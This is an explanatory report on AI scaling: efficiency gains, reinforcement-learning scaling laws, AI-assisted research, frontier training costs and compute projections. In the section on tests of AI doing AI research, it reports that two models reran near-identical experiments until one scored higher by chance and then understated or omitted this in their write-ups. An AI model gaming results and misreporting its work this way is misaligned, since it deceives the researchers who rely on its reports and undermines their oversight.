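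Estimates vary widely partly because companies rarely disclose their training compute, so researchers often fit a trend to a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million times.

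MIRI's figure is also for catching up with levels that other models have already reached. Efficiency at the frontier itself may improve more slowly.

### Six years of data and model recipes

M includes improvements in data as well as in model design. Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from crawls of the whole web, filtered by a classifier that picked out text likely to improve a model.

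Because the training texts differed, Patel and Han compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of losses. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had raised compute efficiency 12.0 times over six years, and better model recipes had raised it 3.7 times. The two effects were nearly independent, since adding them explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains gives a total of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year, which is at the low end of the estimates above.

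The experiment is tiny by frontier standards. On the cost assumptions used earlier, a run of 10¹⁹ operations would cost about $22. Patel and Han give several reasons why their split may not hold at the frontier:

- A small model has little capacity, so poor text does it more harm. A large one may be able to absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts.
- Strict filtering leaves less text. A large run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger and dirtier collection.
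- Developers make that problem worse by training frontier models on far more text than would minimise training compute. They do this to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.
- Much research on model design makes large runs possible at all, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory. An experiment costing $22 never meets those obstacles, so it gives no credit for removing them.

The first three reasons suggest that data matters less at the frontier than in the experiment, and the fourth suggests that model research matters more. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic text, which companies use widely and which could matter a lot if good human-written text runs short.

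### Improvements that only pay in large runs

Using a single multiplier for an improvement means assuming that it helps small and large training runs equally. The benefit of scale-dependent improvements, however, is small or even negative in small runs and grows with training compute. This happens when the new method has a higher scaling exponent than the old one. Let f be the efficiency gain, so the new method needs C/f compute to match the old method at compute C. With hypothetical exponents of 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, f grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.08/0.10), or C^0.2. A twofold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP would then become twentyfold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

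Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern in the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They trained both at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they removed four later refinements from the Transformer at once, its scaling exponent barely changed.

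Extending these curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times over a basic LSTM. The switch to an early Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. All the other innovations in the analysis together contributed a factor of 2.6. Most of the gain may therefore have come from two discoveries whose value grew as companies trained larger models, rather than from a steady stream of new ones.

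Whether models appear to become more efficient over time can also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* converts an earlier set of the paper's figures into doubling times. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute was growing, but would have doubled only about every 13 months in runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the Transformer. Forethought also suspects that the paper understates scale dependence, because other studies put the gain from mixture-of-experts models at 7 to 20 times and found that it grows with compute.

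These numbers are extrapolated from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figure extends the curves more than 100,000-fold. The paper's current text gives a total of 3,360, but Forethought and Epoch AI both quote totals above 20,000 from it, for somewhat larger models. The study also covers nothing after 2023. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year before its essay although training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

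If Gundlach and colleagues are even partly right, though, a company that stops increasing its training compute gives up the direct gain from a larger C, and its existing methods stop becoming more valuable. Research also gets more expensive, because small trials can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A method that would work well in a large run may also fail the small test and never be tried at scale.

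### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which needs a scaling law of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) looking for one. They fitted the pass rate on unseen problems, R, to a curve that flattens out:

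R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of 20 percent for R₀, 60 percent for R_max, 10,000 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1 for B, the pass rate is 40 percent after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50 percent after 30,000 and 56 percent after 90,000. The first tripling of compute adds ten percentage points and the second adds six.

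Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run on a mathematics dataset, and it closely predicted the second 50,000. Many popular changes to the training method only brought the model to its ceiling faster, but others raised the ceiling. For example, doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised it from 52 to 61 percent. As in pretraining, some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones.

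A ceiling of this kind applies to one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues found a higher ceiling with a larger model, and a company can also write harder problems. So the flattening doesn't show that reinforcement learning as a whole is reaching its limit. To avoid the flattening, though, a company has to keep paying for new base models or new training tasks.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most runs stop well before the plateau. It tests a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both laws fitted the data almost perfectly. Their predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more for coding and planning. Developers have been increasing compute tenfold between models, so twice the compute is not far ahead. Even under the simpler law, which is more optimistic because it has no plateau,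 steady gains require exponentially growing compute.

Developers could afford those increases because reinforcement learning initially used little compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Increasing the reinforcement-learning compute tenfold would raise the combined total by only about a third, but another tenfold increase would multiply the new total by about 3.5. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, so developers may already be past the point where such increases add little to total compute.

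Reinforcement learning also taught models to make good use of long reasoning before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. But longer reasoning takes more inference compute, so part of the cost of progress has moved from training to use.

### Can better models speed up their own successors?

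All these laws treat M as something researchers supply from outside. In the feedback argument, M depends on the models themselves, because better models speed up research, research raises M, and a higher M yields better models. If this loop is strong enough, efficiency gains could drive progress in place of growth in compute.

Economists model this with an equation for the production of ideas. In the version used by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, with X for experiment compute,

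growth rate of M = k × X^λ / M^β

The constant k sets the overall pace, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, so each gain in M slows the next one. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and experiment compute stays fixed. If the first doubling of M takes a year, the second takes two years and the third four. To keep M doubling every year, the company has to double its experiment compute every year.

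Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck, so they leave research labour out of their main equation. This rules out a self-sustaining loop. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* instead holds experiment compute constant and lets research labour grow in step with the software, because AI does the research. The two models differ mainly in how far labour can substitute for experiments.

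Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides the loop into three stages. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he reconsidered each stage in light of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

| Stage | Davidson's view after METR's report |
|---|---|
| Better models supply more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Stronger, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold it back |
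| More research effort produces better models | A little stronger |

Experiments matter in the second stage. Davidson argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without a matching speedup in compute growth, which counts against the view that a shortage of compute cancels any gain in labour. The argument depends on AI assistance having caused most of the speedup, which analyses by nostalgebraist and dprkay give some reason to doubt. OpenAI's records don't settle the cause. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the rise coincided with both more compute and wider use of the company's coding agent. OpenAI expects that compute could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

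Ideas get harder to find in the third stage. Researchers summarise this with r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The loop speeds up by itself if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Epoch AI shows published estimates on both sides of 1. These estimates may be too high. Companies were enlarging their training runs throughout the period, so algorithms whose benefits grow with scale would have made efficiency appear to grow faster than it would have at constant compute.

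Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks the error is small. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have roughly tripled. At the 2025 scale, however, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient. A comparison over one year includes only one year's growth in compute, so it exaggerates the gain much less than a comparison with an LSTM does.

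Davidson is guessing that companies measure efficiency this way, and he asks them to publish the figures. His correction also covers only a single step. According to Forethought's notes, each scale of compute makes a new set of improvements possible. If so, a company stuck at one scale might do well for a year and then start to run short of them. The notes also raise the possibility that much larger scales could offer richer sets of improvements than any so far, in which case past rates could overstate or understate future progress.

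### Tests of AI doing AI research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested the whole research process at once by asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new post-training method. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, an existing method to beat and no internet access.

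Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal training time the figure was 15 percent, and Sol seems to have reused older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups understated or omitted this. A company that used such results would need people to check all of them, which would offset part of the labour saved.

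Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the paper but still did not fully match it, so carrying out the idea was difficult even when the models did not have to come up with it.

Results on a broader set of tasks are similar. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results on 45 research tasks, each with a working baseline and a limit of at most 12 GPU-hours. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, while GPT-6 Astra closed 24.9 percent. The two models were released about a month apart. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2 percent. A perfect score is sometimes impossible, and the results include no human score for comparison, so these percentages don't measure how close AI is to replacing a researcher. The low pretraining scores still matter here because scaling laws make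 further progress in pretraining so expensive.

These results are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, where people choose the questions and catch bad results while AI does much of the work in between. This division of work can speed up research well before AI can do it alone. But outside the companies, a general speedup in finding more efficient methods is hard to see. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked records on seven public problems, including training a small language model quickly and improving the chess program Stockfish. None showed a clear acceleration, even though AI had contributed to the records on two of them.

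### If compute growth slows

The basic law gives a rough idea of what slower growth in compute would do. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. The table combines that with 3-fold annual efficiency gains and the illustrative α of 0.05.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly cut in reducible loss | Yearly efficiency gain needed to keep the original pace |
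|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 11.8% | 3× |
| 2× | 8.6% | about 6× |
| None | 5.3% | about 12× |

The middle column is probably optimistic for the lower rows because it assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the old rate. In those rows, scale-dependent methods would improve efficiency less, and researchers might have less compute for experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues include the effect on experiments and conclude that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute. If compute goes from quadrupling each year to doubling, its growth rate halves, and a time horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would then double every 7.2 months. As a partial check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods were nearly constant. Time horizon rose with compute roughly in line with the theory across four orders of magnitude,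 though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

They then applied the result to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that projection, models can do one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay at 80 percent reliability is seven years. Those projections are already outdated. At METR's latest doubling time, models would go from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, in less than ten months.

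That speedup also complicates the theory. The doubling time has roughly halved since METR's first estimate, so either research compute began growing about twice as fast or something other than compute began contributing more. Whitfill and colleagues allow for the second possibility in an appendix that adds research labour to the equation. If labour, human or artificial, keeps growing quickly while compute growth slows, progress still slows, but by less than compute growth does. To keep progress at the same pace, labour growth would have to speed up enough to offset the slower growth in compute.

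## Estimates of what a frontier model costs to build

Scaling laws give the number of arithmetic operations needed for an improvement, but companies pay for it in dollars, and the leading developers publish little about either figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the number of weights, the amount of training data or how long training took for several of their largest recent models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Outsiders therefore have to estimate a model's cost from what they can learn about the hardware used to train it.

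### From chips to dollars

Researchers who estimate training costs start by identifying the chips, counting them and finding out how long the training run lasted. Developers' papers and public statements provide some of this information, and news reports provide more. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI also used satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours of training gives chip-hours. The quickest way to price those is to multiply them by the hourly rate a cloud company charges to rent a chip.

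List prices are often too high, though, because developers usually own their chips or have private deals with a cloud company. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, therefore also estimated the cost of owning the hardware. A chip still works after a training run, so they charged the run only for the value that the chip lost in the meantime. They assumed that chips lose about 28 percent of their value each year as better ones come out:

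value at start = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

cost of run = value at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10, which converts the yearly loss into a continuous rate.

Suppose a company buys 20,000 chips at $40,000 each, including each chip's share of the servers and network, and a year later uses them all for a 100-day training run. By then each chip is worth about $29,000, and together the chips lose about $51 million in value during the run. The run takes 48 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, counting cooling and other equipment, and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, energy adds about $6 million. The run therefore costs about $57 million, but the company had to spend $800 million on hardware before it could start.

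Staff costs involve more guesswork. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in a model's paper, guessed what share of their time each had spent on the model (for most models, a median of 20 percent), and multiplied by typical pay (a median of $330,000 a year, including shares). They left out the data center building, interest on loans and the cost of acquiring data.

These cost estimates are rough. For a run on graphics chips, the 90 percent interval for hardware and energy goes from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against costs known from elsewhere for only two models. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3, implies a cost of $1.98 million, whereas the rental method gave $1.5 million and the ownership method $700,000. For BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, the known cost of about $1.2 million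 fell between the rental and ownership estimates. Both models are tiny by current standards, so this check gives little assurance that the estimates are accurate for runs that cost hundreds of times more.

### Costs from 2016 to 2023

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They used models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Their first summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), covered up to 45 models, and the current version of the paper covers 41.

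Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, called TPUs, made more difference, raising the growth rate to about 3.0-fold a year. The cost of TPUs is uncertain because Google has never sold them.

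Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost, including experiments, of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the cost, research staff 29 to 49 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. Excluding equity pay, the staff portion falls to 19 to 33 percent. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff portion, which is probably unusual, since its paper lists 941 contributors and Google gets its own chips cheaply.

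Staff's share of the development cost barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, because pay and headcount together roughly kept up with compute. The number of named contributors rose from 25 to 284, and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. Four models are too few to show whether this continued. Epoch AI later broke down spending at three companies, but it could not separate staff from other costs at Anthropic, the only one of the three at the frontier.

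The estimates for GPT-4 show how far apart figures for a single model can be:

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Lost hardware value and energy, final training run | $40 million |
| Lost hardware value, experiments included | $90 million |
| Statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | more than $100 million |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million |

Altman's figure, which Fortune (2024) reported, came without a definition. It is more than double the estimate for the final run, but the two are easily reconciled if Altman was counting experiments and staff. The last row, or at least the price of renting that much hardware, is the relevant figure for whether a start-up could afford to build GPT-4. The second row plus staff costs is a better guide to whether GPT-4 repaid its development.

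### Estimates for newer models

The most detailed recent estimate is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the training run took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which comes to $490 million at about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on depreciation and electricity, gave the same total. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $40 million at 13 cents a kilowatt-hour, or 8 percent of the total.

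These numbers rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. They can be checked against the run's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest of any known run. Dividing that by the chip-hours gives 565 trillion operations a second for each chip, or 57 percent of the H100's maximum at the usual 16-bit precision. That is higher than the 15 to 35 percent that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining on the similar H800. At 35 percent, the run would have taken about 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million. xAI may have used lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster, for part of the run, or the estimate of either compute or chip-hours may be wrong.

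Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million if every input were at its low end and $1.2 billion if every input were at its high end, though neither extreme is likely.

Anthropic has given a much lower figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in the same month as GPT-4.5. It told the writer Ethan Mollick that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and that future models would be much bigger (Willison 2025). On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140.5 and GPT-4.5 scores 137. The higher-scoring model may therefore have cost about a tenth as much, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's figure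 includes pretraining a base model that Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have shared with its predecessor.

There is little evidence of this kind for the models of 2026. *The price of the frontier*, a chart by the commentator Poleg of Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, puts the most expensive known training run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since GPT-4, they would have reached about 18 times its cost by then. The lower figure may not mean that growth has slowed, because Epoch AI can only estimate costs for some models, and the ones it misses may well include the largest.

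Stanford HAI explains that Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores when the hardware is unknown. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in a database, but those entries aren't evidence of how much capability a given amount of compute produces, because Epoch had to assume a relationship between the two to make the estimates.

### How fast costs are rising now

Epoch AI's current figure is that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. It gives no method for this number, but its other trends offer a check. The cost of a run is its compute divided by the compute that a dollar buys, so the growth rates divide too. Training compute for the largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and AI chips have delivered 1.49 times more performance per dollar each year since 2023:

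5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4

The match is close, given that the two trends cover different periods. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for compute growth is 4- to 6-fold a year, which implies cost growth of 2.7- to 4.0-fold. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, 2.8-fold a year or a doubling every eight months, falls inside that range. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of 2.4-fold falls just below it, but most of their data come from before 2023.

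Hardware progress has also been less even than the yearly average suggests. Performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Without better chips, a company that wanted to increase its training compute fivefold in a year would have had to spend five times as much.

Starting from an invented run that costs $1 billion, the published growth rates lead to very different bills:

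| Years later | At 2.4× a year | At 2.8× a year | At 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2 | $5.8 billion | $8 billion | $12 billion |
| 3 | $14 billion | $23 billion | $43 billion |

This calculation only extends a past growth rate, so it is not a forecast. Companies may not be willing or able to keep paying for that growth, and a small error in the rate becomes a threefold difference within three years. Extended far enough, the trend gives absurd results. In 2023 Lennart Heim, who then led research on computing power at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned that the hardware cost of one frontier model could in theory exceed the whole of US economic output by the mid-2030s. "At some point you will hit the limits," Heim told Fortune.

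The last figure in the table is already hard to believe. A $43 billion run would cost more than Anthropic now spends in a year on all its compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts that spending at close to $40 billion, annualised from the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending has been growing 4-fold a year, so a $43 billion run is conceivable, but the company would also need the chips and electricity for it, as well as money for experiments.

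### Experiments cost more than the final run

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with everything that three companies spent on compute for research and development (R&D).

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

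Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese companies, had to reveal their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. OpenAI's figures come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, including projections for the rest of the year. Denain and Wu estimated what each company's released models had cost to train, and matched those estimates to spending from about three months before release, since companies pay for a model before releasing it.

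The percentages are approximate, but none of these corrections brings the share for final runs close to half. The video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and excluding all the Hailuo models lowers the company's share to 12.2 percent. Z.ai's total covers only the compute it rented from others for R&D. OpenAI's total includes research compute charged at $1 billion a year over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. Four years would imply $4 billion and lower the share for final runs to about 7 percent.

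In 2024, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar it spent on final runs. If that ratio held for the $43 billion run, the company would need nearly $450 billion of R&D compute in total. So either final runs will have to take a larger share of the budget, or their cost will have to grow more slowly than 3.5-fold a year.

Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller ratio. They multiplied the compute of the final run by between 1.2 and 4 to cover the experiments behind one model. At the median of 2.2, the final run would account for about 45 percent of the compute. Their evidence came from projects with public records, such as BLOOM, whose final run used 37 percent of the project's energy.

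Experiments' share of compute has not necessarily grown from about half to nine tenths, because the two estimates are not directly comparable. Cottier and colleagues counted the work that led to a particular model, while OpenAI's R&D total also includes basic research, models it never released and early work on later ones. Denain and Wu also compare spending, while Cottier and colleagues compare operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so experiments take a smaller share of operations than of spending.

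Headline costs can therefore lead to estimates that are too low or too high. The $490 million quoted for Grok 4 leaves out most of what a frontier company has to spend. The $5 million to $7 million often quoted for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 likewise covers only the final runs, and because those runs were so small, the other work probably cost several times more. But a follower can skip many of the experiments that failed at the leading company, so multiplying the cost of a final run by ten would overstate the cost of catching up.

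If followers save in this way, final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, whether or not copying helped it. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, which doesn't fit the prediction. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

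Before GPT-5, OpenAI raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the break in this pattern to the gains OpenAI could get from post-training. Until reasoning models arrived in late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New post-training methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

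Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, the new methods could match the model with $20 million and $2 million, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. (Epoch AI's own estimate of GPT-4.5's cost is well above $200 million.) OpenAI could then spend more on post-training and overtake GPT-4.5 while still using less compute in total.

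According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or use the saved compute to go further, mostly because of time. Post-training a large model takes longer and needs more compute for experiments, and good training tasks take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI was unsure how much that mattered.

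OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run got smaller.

GPT-5 is an extreme case, but most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 5-fold a year would have meant about 56 times as much. The 5-fold trend describes the largest training runs, some of which produced models that were not especially good. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best models from competing labs. Trends in the largest runs may therefore overstate how much companies had to spend on a final run to reach the frontier.

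Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary because post-training compute was growing perhaps 10-fold every four months and would no longer be a small part of the total within about a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. The fast fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 fits a return to larger runs, though better methods could also have produced it.

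Even the definition of training compute is becoming harder to apply. If a company uses a large model to write training text for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's cost should include the cost of training the large one. Depending on that choice, GPT-5's successors could look expensive or cheap even though the company spent the same amount.

### The price of an old level of performance keeps falling

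The largest training runs have become more expensive, but using a model of any given quality has become cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That price has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08, so about 8 percent of the original price is left after four quarters).

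On a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on games. Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

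An older Epoch AI study found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. It compared prices per million tokens, which can mislead because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens to answer one question. Roodman's cost per question accounts for this.

Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies have been losing money, so some of the fall may reflect a subsidy from investors rather than better technology. Another reader, Mira, argued that a business pays for finished work, including retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and that this cost has probably fallen much more slowly. If so, customers gain less than the fall suggests. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

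The study measures the cost of running a model, not training one. The two can move in opposite directions, because training a small model for longer instead of using a larger one raises the training cost but lowers the price per question. Cheaper chips explain only part of the fall in price. If running costs followed the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, the remaining fall of nearly 9-fold would have to come from smaller models, better software, lower profit margins or subsidies.

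Rising costs at the frontier and falling prices for a fixed level are compatible because the frontier moves. The same is true of training costs alone. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 3-fold each year, as in the standard estimate for pretraining, and that chips improve at 1.49-fold. Training a model to last year's level then costs about 4.5 times less than it did, while a company that wants the new frontier pays 3.5 times more:

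| Year | A run at the new frontier | A run that matches the model of year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $3.5 billion | $224 million |
| 2 | $12 billion | $50 million |
| 3 | $43 billion | $11 million |

The right-hand column leaves out the follower's experiments and depends heavily on the 3-fold figure, for which published estimates range from about 2 to 60. Under any of these estimates, though, a company willing to stay a year or two behind pays less and less for its final runs.

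In Amodei's simplified example, a model earns its revenue in the year after the company trains it. On Roodman's benchmarks, that is when the price of a new level of performance falls fastest, which is awkward timing for the leading company. If a company charged $1 for such a level when it was new, and the early rate of decline lasted a full year, the same level would be available for little more than a cent by the end of that year.

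## Projections of chips, power, data and time

A company willing to spend $43 billion on one training run would still have to find enough chips, electricity and training data. Projection studies estimate how large a run those supplies will allow by a given date. Researchers list the inputs a run needs, estimate how much of each a single developer could get, and convert each amount into the number of operations it would allow. The lowest number is the limit, so a developer with enough power for 10³⁰ operations but only enough chips for 10²⁹ can perform 10²⁹.

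### The 2024 projection

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI used this method to ask whether training compute could keep growing about 4-fold a year until 2030. They considered constraints from power, chips, data and latency, which is the minimum time each training step takes.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
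| Power at several linked US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI's "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use more compute than GPT-4's by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Power would run short first, followed by chips. The hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the study left open whether anyone would pay for it.

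The power estimate is a good example of the method. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that took 27 megawatts. The projected run is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to use energy 4 times more efficiently by then, 8-bit arithmetic to double the saving, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

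27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Epoch AI expected US data centers to have about 90 gigawatts of power by 2030, with 60 going to other uses. If the largest company held a third of the remaining 30 and used 80 percent of its share for training, it would have about 8 gigawatts, enough for the run.

Latency limits the size of training runs because a training program processes text in batches and updates the weights after each one. It has to finish one batch before it starts the next, so a run takes at least the number of batches multiplied by the time per batch. Developers can use bigger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch adds little. Even the low estimate of this limit is about 3,000 times the size of the largest run so far.

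### Training runs and power since 2024

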